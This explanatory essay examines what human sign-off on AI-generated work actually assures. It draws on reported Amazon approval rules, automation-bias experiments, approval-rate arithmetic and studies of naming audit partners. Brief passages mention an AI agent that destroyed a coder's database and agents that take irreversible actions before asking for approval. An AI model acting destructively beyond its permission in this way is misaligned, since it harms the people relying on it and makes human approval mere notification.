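# What Human Sign-Off on AI Outputs Actually Assures

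## What is a human sign-off, and what is it meant to do?

A human sign-off is an identified person's recorded approval of a piece of work for use. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence. Accountants sign audit reports, engineers sign drawings, and doctors sign reports on scans. The approver is the person whose approval the process requires, whether or not they did any of the work. Now that AI systems write a large share of the code, summaries and draft decisions that organisations use, many employers and some laws require a named person to approve this output before it is used. The requirement can serve two different purposes, though people often talk as if a signature achieved both. One is assurance, meaning justified confidence that the work is right. The other is answerability, the duty of an identified person to explain the work and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

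Amazon went through a public argument about such a rule in March 2026. Its retail website and app had failed repeatedly at the start of the month. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives reported losses of about 120,000 orders from an outage on 2 March and a further 6.3 million from one on 5 March. The Financial Times then saw a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the store's technology. According to the Financial Times text quoted in Orosz (2026), *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon's engineers had always reviewed each other's code, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out, but the separate approval for AI-assisted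 work was new.

Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). On its website, Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that none of the outages had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

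A fair amount of the reporting still holds despite the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of the internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting. Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" in changes to the most critical parts of the store. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day period in which engineers changing about 335 such systems reportedly had to get extra approvals and document their changes more fully, whether a person or AI had written the code. After an earlier outage at its cloud division, in December 2025, Amazon confirmed "mandatory peer review for production access", though The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a peer. Outsiders cannot determine what Treadwell's note meant in practice.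 Amazon was certainly adding approvals, but the dispute was over whether one of them applied specifically to AI.

### The jobs an approval can do

Even if the rule had existed exactly as the newspaper described it, the senior engineer's approval could have served any of several purposes. Nobody can judge whether such a rule works without knowing which one was intended.

The most obvious purpose of a human sign-off is to catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of why lawmakers put people into automated decisions, describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag benefit fraud, send out questionnaires and start taking money from people's wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. The two sets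 of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the reviewers' effect, but the figures suggest that reviewers stopped many false accusations and missed many others.

A sign-off can also change how someone works before the review. A junior engineer who knows that a senior colleague will read a change may test it once more before sending it, which helps even if the senior colleague never finds anything. Or the junior engineer may leave the testing to the senior colleague. The delay itself can have some value. Crootof and colleagues include "friction", meaning slowing the pace of automated decisions, among the reasons for involving a human, and Treadwell used the same word.

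*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the modern idea of human oversight partly to aviation, where an operator has to prevent unintended harm, and partly to the debate on autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise a consequential act. Authorising means little unless the person can also decline. Declining takes time, information and standing in the organisation, and the request has to come before the act. If an AI agent asks after it has already done something irreversible, the exchange amounts to notification, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it. The same survey of AI agents notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command.

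Answerability is a separate matter. *A-SAW* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents draft software architecture documents and humans approve them. If no human expert has reviewed a document, its information table names the AI agent that generated it. In production use, the table names a practitioner instead, and "signing is what transfers responsibility". Orosz, by contrast, holds that an engineer who lets an AI tool run without guardrails is responsible for the resulting outage, much as nobody blames the text editor for a bad line of code. If that is right, the rule reported at Amazon would have added a second name to that of an engineer who was already answerable.

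Finally, an organisation may seek human approval because the law requires it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, citing the provision for human intervention in the EU's data protection regulation and the oversight duty in its AI Act. An organisation that needs human approval to operate lawfully has a reason to obtain it even if it expects the approver to find no problems.

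Crootof and colleagues give a longer list of nine roles. Some have nothing to do with accuracy, such as protecting the dignity of the person whom a decision affects, or preserving jobs. They complain that lawmakers who require a human rarely explain what they want the human to do, which makes it impossible to tell whether adding one has worked.

A sign-off can assign responsibility, catch errors or encourage careful work, and it can do one of these without the others. An architect who signs a diagram without reading it takes responsibility for it but provides no assurance. A colleague who glances at a draft and spots a wrong figure improves the work, but nobody will hold that colleague accountable for it. A senior engineer who approves everything may still keep junior engineers careful, at least until they notice. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies,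 warns most strongly about employees who are liable for a badly designed system but have no practical way to stop it, whom it calls "liability buffers".

An approver can also appear to check an output without actually checking it. Rubber-stamping here means approving without a check that could have led to refusal. People who do this are not necessarily lazy or cynical. They may have no alternative if they have only forty seconds per item or no access to the underlying facts.

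### Automation bias

Even a conscientious approver can show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it independently. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. For example, a lawyer might approve an AI-written contract summary that leaves out a penalty clause, without opening the contract to check. A commission error happens when a person follows incorrect output despite having access to information that shows it is wrong. The lawyer would make this error by approving a summary that lists the penalty as €10,000 when it is €100,000 in the contract.

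*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a 1990s experiment that measured how often people miss events an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. In the experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, following a target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

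The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy and had accurate gauges on the same screen. They thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result. The aid was worth using, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who worked alone. But it weakened the human check on its own mistakes, which is the check an organisation hopes to get when it asks a person to sign off AI output.

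Results in medicine are similarly mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. Participants missed errors when the software gave no alert, and they also acted on false alerts.

More recent work suggests that the tendency has carried over to generative AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort finding matters for sign-offs because most approval systems let people approve with one click but require an explanation if they refuse.

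The only AI-related incident that Amazon acknowledges looks like a commission error, because an engineer followed advice that an up-to-date source would presumably have contradicted. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer describes a broader problem, with people so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the habit is.

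### The arithmetic of an approval

The assurance an approval adds depends on three quantities. The base error rate, *e*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the approver stops. The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the approver stops. Automation bias lowers *d*. People can also err by trusting a system too little, which raises *f*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), drawing on human factors research, calls this error "disuse" and says false alarms often cause it.

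The formula follows in a few steps. Of all the outputs, a share *e* is wrong, and the approver lets through a fraction 1 − *d* of those, so wrong work that gets approved makes up *e*(1 − *d*) of the total. Correct work makes up 1 − *e*, and a fraction 1 − *f* of it gets through. Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals gives:

share of approved outputs that are wrong = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

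This is easier to understand as odds. Before any check, the odds that a piece of work is right are (1 − *e*) to *e*. Among approved work, they are (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) to *e*(1 − *d*). Approval therefore multiplies the odds by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). If an approver stops nothing, *d* and *f* are both zero, so the multiplier is 1.

If 1,000 outputs have a base error rate of 5%, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The odds that any given output is right start at 19 to 1.

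Suppose first that the approver catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 4% of the good work. The approver then stops 30 of the 50 wrong outputs and 38 of the 950 correct ones. Of the 932 outputs that pass, 912 are correct and 20, or about 2.1%, are wrong. The odds that an approved output is correct are therefore 45.6 to 1, which is 2.4 times the odds before approval. More than half of the 68 rejections were mistakes, but the approval step was still well worth having if redoing good work takes little effort.

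Now suppose that the approver catches 10% of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the good work. The approver stops five wrong outputs and lets 45 through, along with about 940 correct ones. About 4.6% of the approved work is wrong, compared with 5% without a check, and the odds that an output is correct are 1.1 times what they were before approval. The signature on an approved document looks the same whichever of the two approvers checked it.

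| Catch rate (*d*) | False rejection rate (*f*) | Approved, of 1,000 | Wrong among the approved | Odds of being right multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 5.0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1% | about 986 | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| 60% | 4% | 932 | 2.1% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 58% | about 400 | 0.1% | 42 |

The pair of rates in the last row comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which AI models act as the overseers. An approver with those rates would leave almost no errors in the approved work but would also reject more than half of the acceptable work. Most organisations could not accept that many wrongful rejections, even though the approver looks excellent when judged by the odds alone.

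False rejections do the most damage where the approver replaces the AI's answer with another one. In an experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive or truthful with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, which is worse than the model alone. Because there were only two possible verdicts, this means they overturned between 16% and 27% of the model's correct answers, depending on how many of its wrong ones they corrected.

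The multiplier does not depend on the base error rate, so even a good approver cannot make very bad work reliable. For example, if the reviewed and unreviewed cases in Michigan started out alike, review cut the share of wrong findings from 93% to 44%. That multiplied the odds of a correct finding by about 17, far more than either approver in the worked cases achieves, but the findings were still too often wrong to justify taking money out of anyone's wages.

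The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but real catch rates vary. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports tests in which people checked matches proposed by face recognition systems. At the strictest security setting, the share of false matches that reviewers detected was less than half that at looser settings, presumably because the false matches that survive a strict setting are pairs of people who really look alike. In this way, a better system can leave its human checker with harder errors. If the base error rate halves from 5% to 2.5% but the catch rate drops from 60% to 30%, with false rejections still at 4%, the share of approved work that is wrong falls only from 2.1% to 1.8%.

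### What an approval rate reveals

A high approval rate does not show that a manager is approving an AI system's outputs without reading them, though people often cite it as evidence of this. If the system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches every error and never rejects good work will approve 99% of its outputs, while one who approves everything unread will approve 100%. In a batch of 100 outputs, the expected difference is one rejection. There is also about a 37% chance that the batch contains no errors, in which case the two reviewers leave identical records.

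Refusals don't prove that anyone is checking either. Someone who rejects every twentieth item without looking has a catch rate and a false rejection rate of 5% each, so the multiplier is 1. A perfect approver of a 99% accurate system would pass 99% of the work. The weak approver in the second worked case passes almost as much, 98.6%, but catches only one error in ten.

To tell these people apart, an investigator has to know which outputs were wrong and then look at what the approver did with the wrong ones and the right ones separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for people who receive AI recommendations, counting how often they accept advice that is correct and how often they accept advice that is not, in cases where they had first reached a different answer. (Readers of this literature need to watch the vocabulary. There, the "hit rate" is the share of correct advice that people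 accept, whereas in *Beyond Accuracy* it is the share of errors that the overseer rejects.)

At work, people usually find out late or never whether an approved output was correct. An employer can count the approved changes that later break something, but this misses faults that cause damage nobody notices. It can also plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real items and count how many the approver rejects. Without either count, if Amazon's senior engineers had approved 99% of their junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, that rate would be about equally consistent with excellent reviewing and no reviewing.

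## Did requiring auditors to be named improve audits?

Company audits are a good way to study what naming the approver adds to an approval. Outside accountants have long had to approve the accounts of public companies, but in several countries investors used to learn only the name of the audit firm. Regulators then began requiring the name of the partner in charge, each from a known date, so researchers could compare audits with and without a publicly identified partner.

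### What an audit promises

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm checks them and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, but not certainty, that the statements contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. Auditors test samples and question estimates instead of rechecking every transaction, so a competent audit can still miss an error.

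The engagement partner is the senior accountant in charge of the audit. US standards give this person primary responsibility for planning it and supervising the team, as the Center for Audit Quality (2009), a policy organisation for audit firms, explained in a letter to the regulator. Middle managers do most of the work, according to *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson's summary of their research on CLS Blue Sky Blog. The partner therefore approves work that other people did, much like a manager who approves a draft written by an AI system.

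Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly. The clearest sign of a bad one is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor had approved. But companies announced restatements an average of 786 days after the start of the misstated period, according to *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019). Researchers who want to judge a new rule sooner have to use proxies, which are measurable signs that tend to accompany good or bad audits.

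The most common proxy for audit quality is discretionary accruals. A company's profit differs from the cash it took in because accountants record some sales before customers pay and some costs before the bill arrives. These adjustments are called accruals, and many depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Researchers use a statistical model to predict each company's accruals from its sales, equipment and similar facts. They call the difference between actual and predicted accruals discretionary, or abnormal, and express it as a share of the company's assets. A large difference in either direction suggests that managers may have shifted profit between years and that the auditor let them, but it may also mean that the company had an unusual year.

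Another proxy is whether a company just meets an earnings target, which Cunningham and colleagues define as matching analysts' latest forecast of earnings per share or beating it by no more than one cent. Suspiciously many companies fall in that range, which suggests that some managers adjust their figures to get there. Researchers also count qualified opinions, in which the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated problem. A rise in these could mean that auditors have become more willing to confront their clients, or that the accounts have got worse.

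None of these proxies is a catch rate, because researchers don't know which companies' accounts were wrong before the auditor approved them.

### From a signature to a form

American engagement partners traditionally signed audit reports in their firm's name. In 2006 the EU decided that a natural person had to sign, and two years later an advisory committee to the US Treasury recommended something similar. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, considered the idea in July 2009. It argued that a signature would make partners feel more accountable and would show the public who was responsible. It also said that "the act of signing itself" had psychological effects, and cited the law requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts.

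One board member was not convinced that lead auditors should have to sign, and asked in the PCAOB's *Statement on Concept Release on Requiring the Engagement Partner to Sign*, "what problem would such a requirement solve?" A colleague's statement, also published by the PCAOB, described the signature as a way for the lead auditor to validate the team's work and its opinion.

Audit firms objected strongly. The Center for Audit Quality, whose governing board included the heads of the largest firms, argued that partners already answered to their fellow owners, to the client's audit committee and to regulators who could fine them or bar them from practice. It also argued that an audit depends on the whole firm. For example, a partner doesn't choose the colleague who performs the mandatory second review, and at larger firms a partner who has to consult an internal specialist must generally follow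 the specialist's advice. The Center said that naming one partner might mislead investors, and that fear of lawsuits might make partners reluctant to use their judgement.

The firms had an obvious interest in this argument, and the PCAOB had evidence against part of it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016), which contains the eventual rule and the PCAOB's reasons for it, reports that PCAOB inspectors had found that audit quality varied among partners within the same firm. A firm's quality controls evidently did not make audit quality consistent across its partners. But this variation does not show that naming the weaker partners would improve their work.

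The PCAOB made concessions in stages. In 2011 it proposed that partners keep signing in the firm's name but be identified in a separate sentence in the audit report. Firms still worried that naming partners anywhere in the report would expose them to lawsuits under US securities law, and that companies selling shares would need the partner's formal consent. In December 2015 the PCAOB settled on Rule 3211, which put the name in a new document, Form AP, instead of the audit report. For audit reports issued from 31 January 2017, the firm has to file this form with the PCAOB, normally within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. Anyone can then look up the partner in an online database.

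Cunningham and colleagues quote Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member who had wanted a personal signature. He accepted Rule 3211 as a compromise, but contrasted signing one's name with "simply being identified in a newly developed form". Any authorised partner or officer can certify that form, Form AP, for the firm by typing a name, and the engagement partner may take no part in preparing it. The rule therefore requires the engagement partner to be named publicly, but requires no new sign-off or other action from that partner.

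### Britain and the Netherlands

European rules went further and required a personal signature on the audit report. In the UK, engagement partners had to sign for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared the first year of the requirement with the year before. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies just met an earnings threshold. Auditors issued more qualified reports, and reported earnings became more informative to investors.

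Carcello and Li also matched the British companies with similar ones in the United States and other European countries. In one such comparison, abnormal accruals fell by 4.1% of assets more in Britain than elsewhere. Average audit fees rose by about 0.2%, from $475,900 before the requirement to $477,000 after it, according to the SEC notice. The increase was statistically significant once Carcello and Li had allowed for differences among clients and auditors.

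The timing makes these results hard to interpret. Britain introduced other audit and reporting requirements at about the same time, and the study period includes the financial crisis. Comparing British companies with foreign ones removes the effects of worldwide changes but not of changes specific to Britain. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) has the same problem. It found that more analysts followed British companies after the rule and that the analysts' forecasts became more accurate. Its comparison companies were in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where signature rules had been in force for at least two years.

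The Netherlands had no tradition of personal signatures before its own rule, so an effect should have been easy to see there. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and also with audits in the UK, which had not yet adopted its requirement. The study found no substantial change on several measures, and its power tests suggested that it would probably have detected an economically important effect. According to the SEC notice, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues suspected that Dutch auditors were already highly accountable. Dutch partners had to sign personally, just as British partners did, so the act of signing cannot by itself explain the British improvement.

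### Why two American studies disagree

Two studies of Rule 3211 covered almost the same months of 2017 but reached different conclusions. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) compared the first year of Form AP with the year before and found higher audit quality, higher fees and shorter waits for the audit report. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no effect on quality that they could attribute to the rule. The two teams largely agreed about what happened in 2017 but disagreed about what would have happened without the rule.

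Cunningham and colleagues first repeated the simple comparison. They compared each company's first audit under the rule with its previous one, using between 2,203 and 3,226 US companies depending on the measure. Discretionary accruals fell, as Burke and colleagues had found, and so did a score that estimates how likely a company is to have misstated its accounts. Audit fees rose. One measure worsened, with auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls disagreeing more often with a statistical model's predictions.

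A before-and-after comparison gives the rule credit for everything else that changed between the two years, including the state of the economy and any trend already under way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore turned to difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in a group not affected:

effect of the rule = (newly named, after − newly named, before) − (comparison group, after − comparison group, before)

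The invented figures below show how an apparent improvement can vanish.

| Average discretionary accruals, as a share of assets | Year before | First year of the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies whose partner the rule newly named | 6.0% | 5.0% | −1.0 point |
| Companies whose partner the public already knew | 5.8% | 4.8% | −1.0 point |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | 0 |

The top row shows that discretionary accruals fell by a full point where the rule revealed new information. But they fell just as much where it revealed nothing new, so something other than naming must have caused the fall. This reasoning assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Cunningham and colleagues found that their groups had done so in the preceding year for nearly all the measures, but nobody can check this for the year of the rule.

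A comparison group was hard to find because the rule applied to all US public companies from the same day. The researchers searched the websites of 1,500 companies in a major share index and found 167 that had already posted recordings or transcripts of their 2016 annual meetings that identified the audit partner. They also used companies whose auditors had reported in the seven months before the rule took effect. As a further check they used British companies, whose partners had been signing for years.

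With these comparisons, most of the improvement disappeared. Eight of the nine quality measures showed no statistically significant effect. The exception was how quickly bad news, compared with good news, enters a company's reported earnings, and accounting researchers dispute whether the usual test of this works. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already identified their partners at meetings, but not significantly relative to either of the other groups.

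The null result for discretionary accruals is precise enough to rule out an improvement as large as the British estimate, but not a modest one. Measured against the annual-meeting group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. The British estimate, a fall of 4.1%, is well outside that range.

The comparison groups have weaknesses. Partners may feel less exposed when they are introduced at an annual meeting than when they are listed permanently in a searchable database. If so, Form AP also affected the annual-meeting group, and the method would understate the effect. The companies whose auditors reported before the deadline don't have this problem, but they come from a somewhat different mix of industries. Because the groups have different flaws, the fact that the results on audit quality are much the same with either one is a good reason to believe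 them.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared how much their four main measures changed in the rule's first year with how much they changed the year before. This check needed no comparison group, and three of the four measures showed no difference. They found hints of an effect in riskier audits, where clients had serious weaknesses in their internal controls or faced a high risk of litigation. But they tested eleven characteristics of clients and auditors on several measures, and chance alone would produce a few positive results among so many tests.

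### Longer periods and other formats

A rule might need more than a year to change how people work. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit* (2021) covers up to three years before and after Rule 3211. The abstract reports better audits and higher costs, but the detailed results are weaker and again depend on whether there is a comparison group. The researchers found gains when they looked at US companies alone, but no statistically significant effect when they used British companies as a comparison group.

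Dao, Xu and Liu (2019), in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, reported that where the public knew the partner's name, abnormal accruals were lower and auditors were more likely to detect weaknesses in internal controls. However, according to the 2021 study, their data came from 2013 to 2016, before the rule, when disclosure was voluntary. Companies that volunteered a partner's name may have been the ones that already had careful auditors.

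Canada offers a better test of whether the American result came from putting the name in a separate form. In *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024) examined three requirements that took effect for different Canadian companies at different times. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number in their reports. Auditors of Canadian companies also listed in the United States later had to name the partner on Form AP. A third rule put the partner's name in the audit reports of the remaining companies. The researchers could therefore compare Canadian companies with one another, and they tracked the Quebec rule for longer to look for slow effects.

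Bédard and colleagues tested eight measures of quality, including later restatements, in four separate comparisons. Three of the 32 results were statistically significant, all in the direction of better audits. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two. The Canadian evidence makes it harder to attribute the American null result to the form or the short period. It is also some evidence against the idea that American partners were already too accountable for naming to make a difference, because Bédard and colleagues describe Canadian regulation as less strict. But they did not test a personal signature, so the effect of signing is less certain than the effect of naming.

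### Caution and reputation

Naming the audit partner could change an audit without improving it. Carcello and Rudy Santore (2015) built a mathematical model in which the partner decides how much evidence to gather and whether to accept a client's favourable figures when the evidence is inconclusive. When the partner is publicly named, some of the damage from a failed audit shifts from the firm to the partner. According to the SEC notice's summary of the model, the partner then gathers more evidence and reports more cautiously than the firm would choose.

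As an invented example, suppose another day of testing would cost a firm $5,000 and cut the chance of a damaging failure by one in a thousand. If a failure would cost the firm $4 million, the extra day is worth only $4,000 to it, so the firm would rather stop. A partner who owns 1% of the firm would bear $50 of the cost and gain $40, so the partner would stop too. But if the partner is publicly named and a failure would do $1 million of damage to their career, the extra day is worth another $1,000 to them, which gives them good reason to continue.

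The extra testing may catch errors, but it makes audits more expensive. A very cautious partner will also challenge sound accounts, so the catch rate and the false rejection rate rise together. The 4% increase in fees fits the prediction of extra testing, though it appeared against only one comparison group. The model also leaves out investors, as the PCAOB objected, so it can't show whether the extra caution would benefit society overall.

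Experiments have given mixed results. *What's in a Name?*, a working paper by Abbott, Boland and colleagues, describes two. Cianci and colleagues (2017) found that identifying partners led them to make more aggressive judgements about write-downs, meaning they were readier to accept values that made the company look better. The partners also reported less commitment to their profession. Dao and colleagues note that the effect appeared whether rules required partners to be named or to sign. By contrast, identified partners in a laboratory market run by Brown and colleagues (2018) took on riskier clients but reported less aggressively and more accurately.

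Abbott and colleagues studied going-concern warnings, in which an auditor states doubt about whether a company will survive. These warnings make lawsuits against the auditor less likely, so partners who feared being sued would have reason to issue more of them. In 1,984 yearly records of financially distressed companies, the researchers found that auditors gave fewer first-time warnings once Form AP took effect. The drop occurred only at the four largest firms, where individual partners had been most anonymous. Auditors also missed fewer of the companies that later went bankrupt, which suggests that partners were trying to be accurate and not just cautious. But a new accounting standard on going-concern doubts took effect at about the same time, so Cunningham and colleagues left these warnings out of their study. Abbott and colleagues report that their result holds after they allow for the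 standard.

Publishing an audit partner's name can affect the partner's reputation only if somebody uses the information. Early research found no significant market reaction when firms filed the forms naming partners. But after one of a partner's clients announced a restatement, shares in the partner's other clients returned 0.86 percentage points less than those of other companies affected by the news, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Investors evidently noticed the connection and trusted those clients' accounts less.

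Taiwan has a longer record of this kind, in a database that links partners to the companies they audit and to any sanctions against them. The SEC notice describes a Taiwanese study in which both lenders and shareholders valued the quality of a company's audit partner. In another, when one of a partner's clients had recently restated its accounts, the partner's other clients were more likely to have misstatements, though the link was weaker for experienced partners. In the United States, Burke and colleagues found no link between audit quality and a partner's gender, education, workload or social connections, which a name can also reveal.

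These findings support naming partners, since outsiders can then build up a record of each partner's work and avoid those with a history of failures. Over time this could improve audits by changing who leads them, even if no individual partner works harder.

### Describing the work

The UK later changed what audit reports must contain. For financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013, auditors of companies with a premium listing in London had to describe the main risks of misstatement, the size of error they treated as material, and how the scope of the audit dealt with those risks. Each company's audit committee also had to report the significant issues it had considered and how it had addressed them.

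Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality*, found that abnormal accruals fell by 1.9% of assets, against an average of 6.8%. The likelihood that a company would just meet or beat analysts' forecasts fell by about a quarter. Unlike most of the American gains from naming, these remained when measured against two comparison groups: companies on London's market for smaller firms, which the reform did not cover, and US companies. Fees rose relative to the US companies but not relative to the smaller British ones, and audits took no longer.

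Reid and colleagues suggest that the new reports gave auditors leverage when managers resisted corrections, because auditors could publish their concerns. Partners may also take more care over a test when they have to describe it in public. But the evidence on these reports is weaker than the evidence on naming. It comes from two proxies in the first year of the reform, and the audit committees' new duties may explain some of the improvement.

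### From auditors to approvers of AI work

Every company in the studies of naming already had an engagement partner, and the new rules made that person sign or made the name public. The studies can therefore help to answer whether attaching a name to an existing check improves it. But they don't compare audits with and without an approver, so they can't show whether Amazon, for example, would gain from having senior engineers review AI-assisted changes that no senior engineer had looked at before.

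An engagement partner also has support, time and oversight that many approvers of AI work lack. The Center for Audit Quality describes a trained team, internal specialists, and a second reviewer who examines the significant judgements before the firm issues its report. The partner has time to plan the work and send staff back to look again. The firm and the PCAOB inspect a selection of audits afterwards, and regulators can fine partners or take away their licences. An employee who approves AI-written summaries may have only the summary, a queue and an approve button. Putting that employee's name on the approval is easy, but it doesn't provide the support, time or oversight that an engagement partner has.

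This difference makes it hard to apply the American null result to people who approve AI outputs. If naming partners did little because they were already highly accountable, naming might do more for an approver who currently faces no consequences. But an incentive to check helps only if the person is able to check. A partner who feels newly exposed can order more testing and try to pass on the cost, while an approver without time or information can do little except refuse more often.

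Auditors and approvers of AI work also tend to face different kinds of error. Much of what the proxies for audit quality measure is whether the auditor stood up to managers who wanted flattering figures and whose company paid for the audit. Naming the partner publicly might help because the partner would have more to lose by giving in. An AI system's mistakes often look just like its correct work, and the approver has to notice them before any question of resisting pressure arises.

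The speed of feedback also matters. Abbott and colleagues cite an experiment by Mayhew (2001) in which auditors built reputations for quality when the market rewarded their effort immediately, but did so less when the reward came late. People may notice within minutes when faulty code takes down a website, so a named approver of code could quickly build a good or bad record. If nobody ever notices a wrong figure in an approved summary, it won't affect the approver's reputation.

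## Do people check more carefully when they are held responsible?

Researchers who studied the American rule on naming audit partners could only estimate what would have happened without it. Psychologists can avoid that problem by telling half the people in an experiment that they will have to answer for their decisions, telling the other half nothing, and counting the mistakes in each group. They have run experiments like this for over four decades, including some with people using an automated aid.

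Psychologists study this question by varying accountability, which is close to what answerability means for an approver. The most widely quoted definition, from Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. Sluga notes in the dissertation *Hour of Judgment* that some researchers use a broader definition, under which people are accountable if somebody will evaluate them and can reward or punish them, even if they never have to explain themselves. An approver whose name is recorded in a log may not be accountable under either definition if they expect that nobody will ever look at it.

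### When having to answer helps

Lerner and Tetlock examined when accountability reduces errors of judgement, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse, and found that all three happen. An account of this research published by Government Executive (2017) states that most forms of accountability have no beneficial effect on judgement and choice.

The main theory assumes that people want approval and want to avoid mental effort. If they know what their audience thinks, they can satisfy both wishes by agreeing with it. If they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments that they were right. They have a strong reason to examine the question from several sides and look for objections only when they have made no commitment and don't know what the audience thinks. Tetlock calls this kind of thinking "preemptive self-criticism".

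Sluga describes two of Tetlock's early experiments that support the theory. In one, people had to take a position on controversial social issues. Those who knew the views of the person they would answer to moved towards those views, while those who didn't know wrote more complex private notes. In the other, accountability reduced people's tendency to give too much weight to whatever they read first, but only if they learned before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement.

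Many approvers work under the less helpful conditions. An engineer whose manager wants a release out by Friday knows what the manager wants to hear. A manager who has already promised a client the AI-written report has a position to defend before reading it. If a company works out who approved something only after it has gone wrong, the approver learns they are accountable too late for it to affect the check. Sluga gives the example of managers who inflate performance ratings when they have to face their staff afterwards.

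The evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable only after they have made a decision does harm. Some early experiments found that people who had to justify a past decision put more into a failing course of action, but Sluga notes that a later team failed to reproduce one of these results.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Researchers distinguish between process accountability, where an organisation asks approvers how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability, where it looks only at whether the decision turned out well. Under process accountability, an approver might have to say which figures they compared with the original documents. If they are accountable for the outcome, they are blamed for a serious mistake in the approved report however carefully they read it.

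Outcome accountability depends heavily on luck when errors are uncommon, even though it seems more natural because organisations care about results. Suppose that 5% of an AI system's outputs are wrong and an employee approves 20 outputs without reading any. The employee has a 36% chance of a perfect record. A colleague who catches 60% of errors would still let at least one through in about a third of such batches. A manager who judged each of them on one batch would quite often prefer the employee who read nothing.

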